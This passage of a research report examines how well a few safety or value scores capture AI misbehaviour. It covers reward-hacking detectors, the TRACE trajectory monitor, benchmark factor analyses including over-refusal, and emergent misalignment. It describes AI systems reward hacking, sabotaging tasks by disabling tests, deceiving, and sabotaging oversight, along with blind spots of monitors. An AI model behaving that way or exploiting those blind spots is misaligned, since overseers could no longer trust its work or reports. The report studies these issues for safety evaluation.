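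Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced this with a test of each response. They measured its Mahalanobis distance from the old responses, which gives more weight to shifts in directions where the old responses vary less. The alarm is the share of new responses so distant that fewer than 1% of old ones should be as far away. Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked responses appeared as outliers. In the team's published comparison, which covered one model and dataset, hacked and normal responses overlapped heavily when measured by ordinary Euclidean distance.

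This is good evidence that compression can make misbehavior easier to see. In a reward model without a bottleneck, outliers didn't reliably indicate hacking. The bottleneck removed much of the variation unrelated to preference, so the outliers that remained were more likely to indicate hacking.

The results were weaker on prompts that test whether a model avoids harm, where Miao and colleagues found that some hacking remained with InfoRM alone. With Qwen2.5-7B, InfoRM won 29.7% of comparisons and lost 37.8% against an ordinary reward model with the usual penalty for drifting from the original language model. Adding a penalty on Mahalanobis distance during training changed this to 33.9% wins and 27.1% losses.

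InfoRM would probably be much less useful for the running example. If raters see only a report that the program now works, they may prefer the response that sabotaged the task. Information about the disabled test would then not help predict their choice, so training would tend to discard it. The alarm also has a false-alarm rate of about 1% by design. Even if all ten sabotage transcripts were outliers, the flagged share would rise only from about 1% to 1.1%, although someone could still read the roughly 110 flagged transcripts.

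### TRACE and the raw trajectory

*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a safety label as the relevance variable. Its system classifies an agent's trajectory (the full record of actions and results) as safe or unsafe. Evidence of danger can be spread over many steps that each look harmless, so a filter that checks one step at a time may miss it.

The first part of TRACE, the Compressor, is a language model that reads the trajectory followed by 16 trainable markers. Its internal states at those markers form the compressed description. The second part, the Reader, receives the full raw trajectory and the compressed description, and estimates the probability that the trajectory is unsafe. The team trains both parts together on trajectories labeled safe or unsafe, but leaves the underlying language models mostly frozen.

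With Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, accuracy on three benchmarks was:

| Method | ASSEBench | Pre-Ex-Bench | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.2% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| MAGE, which updates a short written memory at each step | 83.1% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| TRACE | 91.6% | 92.1% | 93.4% |

The advantage is large on ASSEBench and small on the other two. R-Judge cases average only two or three turns, so there is less scattered evidence to collect.

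Hong and colleagues also tested how text length affects the methods, using 200 cases from the LongSafety benchmark. They split each text into paragraphs, put the most safety-relevant ones first, and then added increasing amounts of the rest. As the texts grew to over 8,000 words, TRACE's safety rate, the benchmark's measure of performance, fell from about 79% to 76%, while MAGE's fell from about 78% to 55%. This supports the idea that reading everything before deciding what to keep works better. But real trajectories don't put the relevant evidence first, so the result may not apply to them.

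The compressed description contributes to these results. Replacing the trained markers with random ones lowered accuracy on ASSEBench from 91.6% to 70.8%. Removing the compressed description lowered accuracy on R-Judge from 93.4% to 47.9%, about chance level. The R-Judge drop is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the Reader is frozen apart from a final layer. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 92.4% on R-Judge from the raw trajectory alone.

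The team gives the Reader the raw trajectory because compression discards details that may matter. In an appendix, they show that the compressed description would be enough on its own if it preserved everything the trajectory reveals about the underlying risks, which in this report's notation means I(*D*; *T* | *V*) = 0. They doubt this holds exactly, even though they trained the description on safety labels and it has 16 vectors with thousands of coordinates each. An evaluator who keeps three or four value scores has much less reason to assume this about them.

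TRACE is only loosely an information bottleneck. Its training minimizes prediction errors and has no term for I(*T*; *V*), so the compression comes from the fixed number of markers. Hong and colleagues use the theory to explain heuristically why about 16 markers often worked best and many more made the results worse. They also note that the system is harder to audit because people can't read the compressed description directly. They describe its performance on kinds of risk missing from the training labels as an open question.

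The benchmarks also contain a far higher share of unsafe cases than ordinary use does. The published accuracy, precision and recall figures imply that about 42% of the ASSEBench test cases are unsafe, so the 0.0114-bit ceiling doesn't apply to them. The same figures imply that the Qwen3-8B version catches 87% of unsafe trajectories and wrongly flags about 5% of safe ones. At those rates, it would find about nine of the ten sabotage transcripts in the running example, along with roughly 530 false alarms, and one person would need about nine days to read them all.

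## How many dimensions safety scores need

We can work out from theory what a summary with a given number of dimensions will drop, but we need data to find out how many dimensions real safety results require. In 2026, several teams estimated this number from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts with rules for scoring the answers. Their estimates range from no shared dimension to about seven. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the data they analyzed.

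### Telling difficulty apart from a second dimension

A model might refuse nearly all of one group of harmful requests but only half of another. The two groups might test different tendencies, or the same tendency at two levels of difficulty. Item response theory, a statistical method from human testing, separates these explanations by estimating each item's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together.

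In the two-parameter version, the probability that model *i* passes item *j* is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))).

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, which on a refusal test means how reliably it refuses. The difficulty bⱼ is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing the item. The discrimination aⱼ controls how sharply that chance rises around that point. A model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty passes 88% of the time when the discrimination is 2, but only 62% when it is 0.5.

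When each model has a single ability θ, the more able of two models has a better chance of success on every item with positive discrimination. If one model is clearly better at refusing direct requests and another at refusing requests hidden in a long story, a single θ per model cannot reproduce both results. The multidimensional version gives each model several abilities and each item a separate discrimination for each ability. It sums aⱼₖ(θᵢₖ − bⱼₖ) over the dimensions *k* before computing the probability.

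### The HarmBench audit

HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, averages five datasets into one safety score. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether the part about refusing harmful requests measures a single attribute. Four of the datasets seemed relevant, but on three of them models passed 92% to 94% of items on average, which left too little variation to analyze. On the fourth, HarmBench, the average was 67%.

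The team analyzed the answers of 81 models to 398 HarmBench items. Two judge models had graded each answer, and an answer counted as a pass only if both gave it full marks. Of the items, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 place the request in a longer context, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. HarmBench also sorts them into seven subject areas, such as cybercrime and misinformation.

For each of five random splits, the team hid 20% of the answers, fitted each version of the theory to the rest, and measured its log-loss on the hidden answers. These losses use natural logarithms, so each unit equals 1.44 of the bits used earlier.

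| Version | Dimensions | Held-out log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 |
| Equal discrimination for all items | 1 | 0.330 |
| Two-parameter plus a minimum chance of passing | 1 | 0.322 |
| Two-parameter, unnamed dimensions | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Two-parameter, one dimension per request type | 3 | 0.258 |
| Two-parameter, one dimension per subject area | 7 | 0.255 |

The 0.470 in the first row probably results from a fitting failure. The two-parameter formula includes equal discrimination as a special case, so it should fit the training data at least as well, but judging by the published fit statistics, it did much worse. The fair comparison is between 0.322, the best result with one dimension, and 0.258 with three. Three dimensions did better in all five splits.

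The best one-dimensional fit gave the actual outcome a typical probability of about 72%, and the three-dimensional fit gave it 77%. As a baseline, forecasting the overall pass rate of 67% for every answer would give a loss of about 0.63. One dimension isn't enough, but a single ability, together with the item difficulties, reduces the loss from this baseline by roughly five sixths as much as three abilities do.

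The unnamed dimensions did worse than the named ones even though they could take any form. Three unnamed dimensions require estimating 2,631 quantities, compared with 1,039 for the three named ones, and 81 models don't provide enough data to estimate the larger number well.

Copyright items account for much of the separation. Across models, the abilities for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, while the copyright ability correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues note that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorized in training, and much less on whether it recognizes a harmful request. When they removed the copyright items, separating direct from contextual requests still helped in every split, but it reduced the loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. For an evaluator more concerned with weapons and cyberattacks than with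 copyright, a single refusal score probably loses less information than the headline comparison suggests.

### Matching models from different developers

The audit also checked whether a model's developer matters once its ability is known. If one tendency to refuse explains all the answers, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same ability should have the same chance of passing any item. The team sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three ability bands and compared pass rates within each band. It then simulated 5,000 tables in which the developer had no effect, to decide which differences were too large to be chance.

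The team flagged 13 items when it matched models on the single score, but only one remained when it matched them separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests. This suggests that models with equal overall scores often reached them in different ways, for example by being strict about copyright and lenient elsewhere. The single score made these differences look like peculiarities of individual items.

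The drop from 13 to 1 doesn't prove that the developers' models behave alike. The team estimated the separate abilities from the same items it was testing, so a real difference between developers could have become part of the ability estimates. Two cybercrime items also stayed flagged when the team matched models by subject area.

### Three factors in eight benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that covers more kinds of safety. The researchers tested 192 models on eight benchmarks and analyzed the 134 with complete results. They fitted the two-parameter formula to each benchmark separately, which gave each model eight ability scores. They then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying variables that could reproduce the correlations among the eight scores.

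One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The team interprets the three as follows:

| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark at one end, OR-Bench-Hard at the other |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

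Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated (correlation 0.01), so neither can substitute for the other. Refusal strictness and contextual harm had a correlation of 0.65. The names need some caution because Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, falls under truthfulness, and the team describes its labels as summaries of a pattern that nobody has yet validated.

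The number three is also less certain than the percentages suggest. Horn's parallel analysis, a common check, generates many random tables of the same size and keeps a factor only if it is stronger than the corresponding factor in nearly all of them. One version kept three factors and another kept two. When the team skipped the eight abilities and fitted the individual answers directly, one statistical criterion favored two dimensions, but predictions for held-out models were still improving slightly at four. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion, which seems right.

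The 77% also applies only to the eight abilities. Reducing each benchmark to one ability had already discarded any pattern within that benchmark, including the kind of separation the HarmBench audit found.

### How strict refusal and over-refusal cancel

OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model passes by answering them. Models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse these more often. Across models, OR-Bench-Hard scores correlate with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores at between −0.67 and −0.77, while HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores correlate with each other at 0.89.

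Suppose a strict model refuses 95% of harmful requests but answers 40% of harmless ones, while a lenient model refuses 60% and answers 75%. Averaging the two scores gives 67.5% for each model. Someone who sees only the average can't tell the models apart, although the lenient one complies with eight times as many harmful requests.

The same thing happens across the 134 models. If we standardize the three benchmarks and average them, the correlations above imply that the average has only a quarter of the variance it would have if OR-Bench-Hard were reversed. The signal the tests share mostly cancels, so the average depends more on what is specific to each test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the effect by trying to reproduce the models' ranking on this average from 25 well-chosen items. The correlation with the full ranking was 0.79, and it rose to 0.96 after they reversed OR-Bench-Hard.

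Reversing the score solves the statistical problem, but the result measures strictness. A model that refused every request would rank first, whereas the original average penalized it. An evaluator who needs to know about both dangerous compliance and needless refusal should report two numbers, because any combined score assumes a particular tradeoff between them.

### Failures that every model shares

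Before fitting anything, the team removed items that had no valid answers or on which every model got the same result. This reduced the suite from 5,255 items to 5,067. Removing such items is standard practice, because an item that all models pass or all models fail can't show which of them is safer and has no finite difficulty under the theory.

Most of the removed items were probably ones that every model passed, but the rule also removes items that every model failed. If all 134 models gave working instructions for the same attack, that item would have zero variance and be removed. A regulator deciding whether any of the models should be on sale would then miss the most important result, although the item wouldn't help a developer choose between them.

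A milder form of this problem affects the items that remain. The information an item gives about a model's ability is proportional to a² P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing. With equal discrimination, an item that the model passes 99% of the time provides only 4% as much information as one it passes half the time. Adaptive tests use this formula to pick the next item. With about ten items each, they estimated scores on several of the benchmarks at 97% to 99% lower cost. But such tests tend to skip items that a model should almost never fail, including those where a failure would be most alarming. The study's person-fit tests use surprising answers of this kind to flag models whose results don't match their estimated ability.

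These dimensions describe differences between models, so they can't show how dangerous the whole group is. An evaluator can easily fix this by reporting the scores with a list of the items that every model failed.

### Principal components of Petri's rubric

Petri, the auditing tool described earlier, grades each transcript on 38 default dimensions. Gautam and colleagues ran it on their Norwegian safety scenarios with several sizes of one model family, in both ordinary versions and versions modified not to refuse. They then sorted the dimensions by how often they registered anything:

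- 13 never did.
- 8 did so in fewer than 5% of transcripts.
- 3 did so more often but showed no clear difference between ordinary and modified models, or between small and large ones.
- 14 were active and showed such a difference.

The team applied principal component analysis to the 14. The first component explained 52.7% of the variance, the first four explained 80%, and the first six explained 90%. A rubric with 38 columns therefore contains about six columns' worth of variation in this setting, and a shorter report could reasonably use six numbers.

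But the 5% threshold had removed rare behavior before the analysis began. A dimension for sabotage would have been dropped even if sabotage had occurred in 1 of every 25 transcripts. None of the 14 active dimensions concerns self-preservation or power-seeking, two of the behaviors that Petri's first scenarios covered. Small models answering questions in Norwegian may not have shown these behaviors. An evaluator still can't learn from the six components what would happen if a more capable model did.

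The first component is also large partly because four of the active dimensions, "concerning", "concerning with no mitigating factors", "disappointing" and "needs attention", express nearly the same verdict. Including models modified to comply with harmful requests probably enlarged the component further, since those models differ greatly from the others along this direction.

Some variation between models is unrelated to safety. Scores for "unprompted bizarre behavior" varied strongly between models, mainly because smaller models behaved more oddly. For two of the three model sizes, these scores distinguished ordinary models from modified ones no better than chance.

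### Agent benchmarks with no common factor

A single safety score makes the most sense if different tests rank models in a similar order. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) checked this for 18 models on three agent benchmarks. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and identifies the unsafe ones. InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the data it retrieves. AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful multi-step tasks.

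The rankings differed a lot. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models, 0.89 out of 1. But on R-Judge, it was the worst at recognizing harmless records, correctly clearing only 4% of them. This may be partly because AgentHarm gives credit when an agent tries to do harm and fails, so a model can look safe because it is incompetent.

The team then ran a principal component analysis on the three safety scores and two tests of general knowledge. The first component explained 48.7% of the variance with raw scores and 40.8% with ranks. Horn's parallel analysis of the ranks kept no factors. The published threshold implies that the first component exceeds about 44% in 5% of random tables of this size. Only the raw-score result would pass that threshold, so the evidence for a common factor depends on the choice between raw scores and ranks, about which analysts could reasonably disagree.

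Wang and colleagues do not say whether the benchmarks share underlying factors. Eighteen models are too few to show that the benchmarks have nothing in common. But an evaluator who wants to merge the three scores into one needs positive evidence that they measure the same thing, and this study provides very little.

### Cybersecurity tasks with one dominant component

Tests of cybersecurity knowledge and skill gave the opposite result. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) found that the first component explained 95.25% of the variance in the scores of 10 models on 23 tasks. They conclude that most of the tasks measure the same broad performance, so more tasks of this kind would add little information.

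The figure may instead measure how much the models agree on which tasks get high and low scores, because the team describes a table with 23 rows for tasks and 10 columns for models, and standardized the columns. Suppose every model scores about 90% on factual questions and 40% on identifying attackers. The first component would then explain nearly all the variance, even if the remaining differences between models had no common pattern.

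Other results in the study fit this second reading better. Two of the benchmarks have very similar tasks for rating the severity of software vulnerabilities and for identifying attackers. Their rankings of the 10 models on these tasks agreed only weakly, at 0.29 and 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This would be surprising if a single axis accounted for 95% of the differences between models, although Berriche and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to incompatible scoring rules.

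Scoring rules can also create variance in the scores. One benchmark made models stop writing at the first line break, and Qwen3.6 produced a line break before giving any answer. It scored 0% at first and 85.9% after the team fixed the problem. Components fitted to the original scores would partly reflect whether the software could read each model's formatting.

The result is about what models know and can do. A model that excels at cybersecurity could use that ability to protect a system or break into one, and these tasks don't measure which it would choose.

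### Explained variance and safety importance

The percentages above aren't directly comparable, so the lower figure for Anthropic's four axes doesn't make them a worse summary than the three factors in the eight-benchmark study. The three factors explain 77% of the variance in 134 models' overall abilities on eight tests, after averaging has removed most of the variety within each model. The four axes explain 15% of the variance in 339 separate labels on single conversations.

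The share also depends on which items a test includes. Copyright has its own dimension in HarmBench partly because a quarter of the items are about it. If HarmBench had only five copyright items, the same difference between models would have very little effect on the fit.

A large component can measure something other than the attribute a benchmark is named for. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks and argues that the dominant factor in such scores tends to be a proxy for model size. Controlling for size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. If a similar factor dominates a set of safety scores, an evaluator could report a summary that captures most of the variance but mainly reflects model size.

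What a few dimensions leave unexplained can be harmless or critical, whatever its percentage. If one of the 81 models in the HarmBench audit gave useful answers to three requests about chemical weapons that every other model refused, those would be 3 answers out of 32,238. Even if the three-dimensional fit had given each of these failures only a 1% chance, they would raise the average log-loss by about 0.0004. The loss varied between random splits by 0.006, about 14 times as much, so readers could not tell from the published losses whether such a model was in the data.

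The unexplained 23% in the eight-benchmark study doesn't necessarily hide a danger either. Much of it may be estimation error or the wording of particular tests. In the notation used earlier, the question is whether I(*D*; *T* | *V*) is greater than zero. That can't be determined from a percentage of variance, which is calculated without *D*, the dangerous behavior.

### Small pools of related models

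Studies of human tests often have thousands of test-takers. The safety and cybersecurity benchmark studies above have between 10 and 134 models, and the analysis of Petri's rubric has only six. Small pools can produce misleading correlations. Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between recognizing harmless records on R-Judge and doing well on AgentHarm. In their first seven models, the correlation had been −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. When they drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

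If the models were independent, an observed correlation of −0.64 among seven of them would be consistent with a true value from about −0.94 to +0.22. For a correlation near zero, the margin is about 0.47 either way with 18 models and 0.17 with 134. The real margins are probably wider because models from the same developer often share training data and methods. Removing one developer's models from the 18-model analysis gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on the developer.

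Estimates for single items are also unreliable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and picked the 25 AdvBench items that best separated the models in the first half. In the second half, these items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Adding assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%.

A larger pool might also need more dimensions, as in EigenBench, where it took about 30 to describe the kindness of 37 varied models. The pools also go out of date quickly. The newest OpenAI model in the HarmBench audit is GPT-5.1, from November 2025, and the agent study's 18 models date from 2024 and 2025. Adding models would help settle how many dimensions describe the differences that are common among them. But if the next model fails in a way that no earlier one did, the existing dimensions won't capture the failure, and the first sign of it may be a few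 answers that the fit predicted badly.

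## When a few dimensions do carry the safety signal

Evaluators can use value scores to anticipate dangerous behavior that nobody has observed yet, as long as it correlates with something common enough to measure. Studies from 2025 and 2026 support this, and some found a possible cause inside the models.

### Ranking values by what a model chooses

Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, built LitmusValues, a test that ranks a model's values by what it does when they conflict. The team took 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and care, from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. The ranking then takes four steps:

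1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet expands short yes/no questions about AI risk into detailed dilemmas, and the team samples 3,000 of them. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but shutting that AI down would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients.
2. Claude lists the values that support each of the two possible actions. Truthfulness might support reporting the manipulation, for instance, and protection might support hiding it.
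3. The model under test picks an action. The values behind that action count as winning against the values behind the other.
4. The wins and losses give each value an Elo rating, and the ratings give the ranking.

When asked directly about their values, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave rankings that correlated slightly negatively with their rankings from the dilemmas (−0.12 and −0.32). Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first in the dilemmas.

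Chiu and colleagues then checked which values were associated with seven risky behaviors in the dilemmas. Actions supported by truthfulness were 0.22 times as likely to involve power-seeking as other actions, while those supported by creativity were 2.89 times as likely. Even actions supported by care were 1.98 times as likely to violate someone's privacy and 1.69 times as likely to involve deception. These ratios partly reflect how Claude wrote the dilemmas, since it also labeled the values and risks of every action.

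Comparing the rankings with HarmBench scores is a better test, because HarmBench measures behavior that the dilemmas don't cover, namely resistance to misuse such as cybercrime. Across 28 models, those that gave more priority to privacy, truthfulness or respect tended to be safer (correlations of 0.51, 0.43 and 0.40), while those that gave more priority to sustainability, learning or care tended to be less safe (−0.55, −0.49 and −0.48).

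Six of the 16 correlations were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. This is decent evidence that the rankings carry safety-relevant signal, but the individual figures are uncertain. With 28 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.51 is consistent with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.7, and only the correlation for sustainability would remain significant after a strict correction for testing 16 values. Even if privacy's observed correlation is accurate, privacy accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the models' safety ranks.

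### Five factors from the models' own answers

In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived their dimensions from text written by language models. Software extracted the values in that text and merged near-duplicates. The team then measured these values in 33 models, each with 21 prompts designed to bring out particular values, which gave 693 test subjects. Principal component analysis reduced the results to five factors.

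| Factor | Values with much weight | Effect on predicted safety |
|---|---|---|
| Social Responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | Raises it |
| Risk-Taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | Lowers it |
| Rule-Following | Realism, order, responsibility | Raises it |
| Self-Competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | Lowers it |
| Rationality | Objectivity, reliance on evidence, logic | Raises it |

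To test the factors, Ye and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to predict which of two models scored better on SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark. Guessing would be right half the time. Predictions from the five factors were 87% accurate, compared with 81% for the four broad groups in Schwartz's theory of human values and 74% for his ten basic values. The spreads were 9, 15 and 16 percentage points respectively, so the five factors' advantage over the four groups could easily be chance. The ten values did worse than the four groups, which suggests that extra dimensions can hurt when there are few models to learn from.

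Five numbers therefore kept most of the information that distinguished safer models from less safe ones on this benchmark. But the team measured the models' values from their answers to SALAD-Bench's own prompts. A model that refused many harmful requests would probably look both rule-following and safe, so this task is much easier than predicting safety from everyday conversations. Each model's value profile was similar on a separate set of psychological test prompts (average correlation 0.87), which does support the classifier.

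### Narrow training that changes behavior broadly

Training experiments suggest why a few dimensions might be enough. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result they called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of misaligned answers depends strongly on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions Betley's team had selected, but only 6% on a broader set of 48.

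If many kinds of misbehavior appear together, an evaluator can measure a common one and learn something about the others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for a shared cause. They first showed that fine-tuning a model on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect as fine-tuning it on insecure code. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, each with its own direction. Out of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they shortlisted 1,000 whose activity rose after harmful fine-tuning.

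The team tested these features by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's activity while it generates text. The most influential feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team named it "toxic persona". Steering toward it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in this feature alone also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across the kinds of training data the team examined.

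The activity of a single feature, the toxic persona feature, sometimes indicated a problem when the misalignment score was 0%. It had already risen substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas the score rose above zero only at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. In another experiment, a model trained to cheat on coding problems also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, although it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature was more active in that model too.

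Wang and colleagues caution that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew what misbehavior to look for, a model could grade it reliably, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. An evaluator looking for an unknown problem would have none of these advantages.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that represents a trait such as deceptiveness. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) computes one for each of 53 traits by taking the model's average activity over responses that express the trait and subtracting the average over responses that don't. An evaluator can measure how far a new response lies along that direction.

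These directions seem to be a stable part of how models work. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors extracted early in a model's initial training still steered the same traits after all later training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered single features in four open-weight models. This produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned ones nearly to normal. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes earlier work that found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models but didn't show whether the same components were responsible.

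Nadaf tested whether a small set of directions in a model's internal activity helps cause emergent misalignment. Before any harmful training, Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same responses twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one. The differences in the model's internal activity defined the directions, which lie in a space with 5,120 dimensions. Fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7% of the model's answers broadly misaligned. Blocking the directions throughout fine-tuning reduced that to 0.0%, while blocking the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

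This is strong evidence for a shared cause in that model, but blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice. The intervention may have removed its ability to act as any kind of bad adviser. Blocking the directions after fine-tuning instead removed only 36% of the misalignment. Either the rest reached the model's answers by other routes or this later intervention was too weak. If there are other routes, an evaluator who monitors only these directions would miss some of the misbehavior.

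The effect is also more reliable in some settings than in others. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment and its reversal were highly sensitive to minor features of the training data, and suggests that some reported effects may be artifacts of the data or the evaluation. But in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterward. That would be hard to explain if the whole effect were an accident of the training data.

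### Whether values themselves are simple

Some people take these findings as evidence that values are low-dimensional. A separate argument for the same conclusion starts from how hard values are to learn. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches an expert act and infers what the expert is trying to achieve. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proved that if the expert's goals are a weighted mix of *k* known features, it is enough to watch

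*m* = 2*k* / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2*k*/δ)

demonstrations. Here ε is the acceptable shortfall in performance, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and γ sets how much future outcomes count. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives about 21 billion demonstrations for 1,000 features and 120 million for ten. According to this argument, learning human values is practical only if they reduce to a few dimensions. The inconsistency of human values would then be a good sign, because lossy compression tends to produce inconsistency.

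The formula doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Abbeel and Ng proved that this many demonstrations are enough, but far fewer might also be enough. They also assumed that the learner already knows which features matter, and most of the difficulty in learning human values may be in finding those features.

The evidence from inside models has a different problem, because a direction can identify a concept without containing the information that makes it up. One direction in GPT-4o can switch on the toxic persona, but what the persona says depends on how the rest of the network responds. Someone who had the direction's coordinates but not the model couldn't tell that it would lead GPT-4o to recommend crimes.

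The full concept is also limited in size. A model with 8 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 8 gigabytes, which must hold its understanding of good and bad along with everything else it knows. That still leaves room for far more detail than a few scores can capture.

A high reading on the toxic persona feature would give an evaluator good reason to investigate a model, but it wouldn't show what the model is likely to do. Wang and colleagues found that steering toward the feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering toward a feature related to sarcasm could produce the errors. Different training data also led to different mixtures of misbehavior.

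### One score for eight kinds of misbehavior

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured how much a single score leaves out. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then tested the 104 resulting models for eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If a behavior's rate was *r* before fine-tuning and *r*′ afterwards, its shift was

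(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*),

so 0 means no change and 1 means the model now always misbehaves.

One dimension, the first principal component, explained 77.5% of the variance and gave positive weight to all eight behaviors. The effective number of dimensions, calculated as 1 divided by the sum of the components' squared shares of the variance, was 1.63, compared with about 7.4 if the behaviors had been unrelated. The usual measure, the share of misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, had a correlation of 0.84 with the average shift. An evaluator can therefore learn a lot from one number about how badly fine-tuning has damaged a model.

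The rate on Betley's questions is much less informative about which behaviors changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, the two models in the typical pair differed by 0.28 on at least one behavior, four times what measurement noise would produce. Fine-tuning on wrong mathematics gave an average rate of 0.00 on Betley's questions but an average deception shift of 0.31.

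The overall average correlated most weakly with deception (0.65) and help with weapons (0.59), while its correlations with the other six behaviors ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. An evaluator would especially want to catch both. Help with weapons shifted little in any model, which may explain part of its low correlation, but deception shifted a lot.

The figure of 1.63 probably also makes misalignment look simpler than it is. Before the analysis, Domingues and colleagues subtracted the average profile for each dataset, which removed most of the differences between one kind of bad training and another. The remaining variation was mainly in how strongly each model reacted, with average shifts ranging from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. An evaluator who doesn't know what went wrong in training also has to deal with the differences that the team removed.

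### Predicting what training on one value will change

Harmful fine-tuning is an extreme case. Developers usually try to strengthen good values, and they need to know what else this will change. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied this with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. They trained copies of four open-weight models, each copy on a single value. Their main comparison covers 49 of the values and two training methods across the four models, for a total of 392 fine-tuned models.

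The team then measured each copy's support for the other values in 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. Suppose a model chooses in favor of kindness 60% of the time, and training it on honesty raises this to 80%. That is half the possible increase, so the effect of honesty on kindness is 0.5.

Similarity between two values, measured before any training, predicted these effects only partly. Similarity between written descriptions of the values was nearly useless, with a correlation of 0.05. The best methods used the model's internal activity while it applied the values, as persona vectors do, and reached 0.45. No similarity measure could have exceeded 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty might affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty.

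This is a big improvement over descriptions, but it still leaves most of the effects unexplained. The best methods reached a squared correlation of 0.20, about a quarter of the possible 0.79. More dimensions might not solve this, since persona vectors already have thousands of coordinates. Predictions of how a model will change in training will often be wrong if they rely on a few value scores.

The low figure for descriptions matters for value spaces because Huang and colleagues built their 2025 hierarchy by grouping values with similar names. Liu and colleagues regrouped its 266 second-level values into four categories by their persona vectors. They measured how well each system kept together values that had similar effects in training, and expressed the score in standard deviations above a random grouping. The four new categories scored 2.61, the 16 in LitmusValues scored 1.62 and the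 2025 hierarchy scored 0.95, so how researchers choose categories can matter more than how many they keep.

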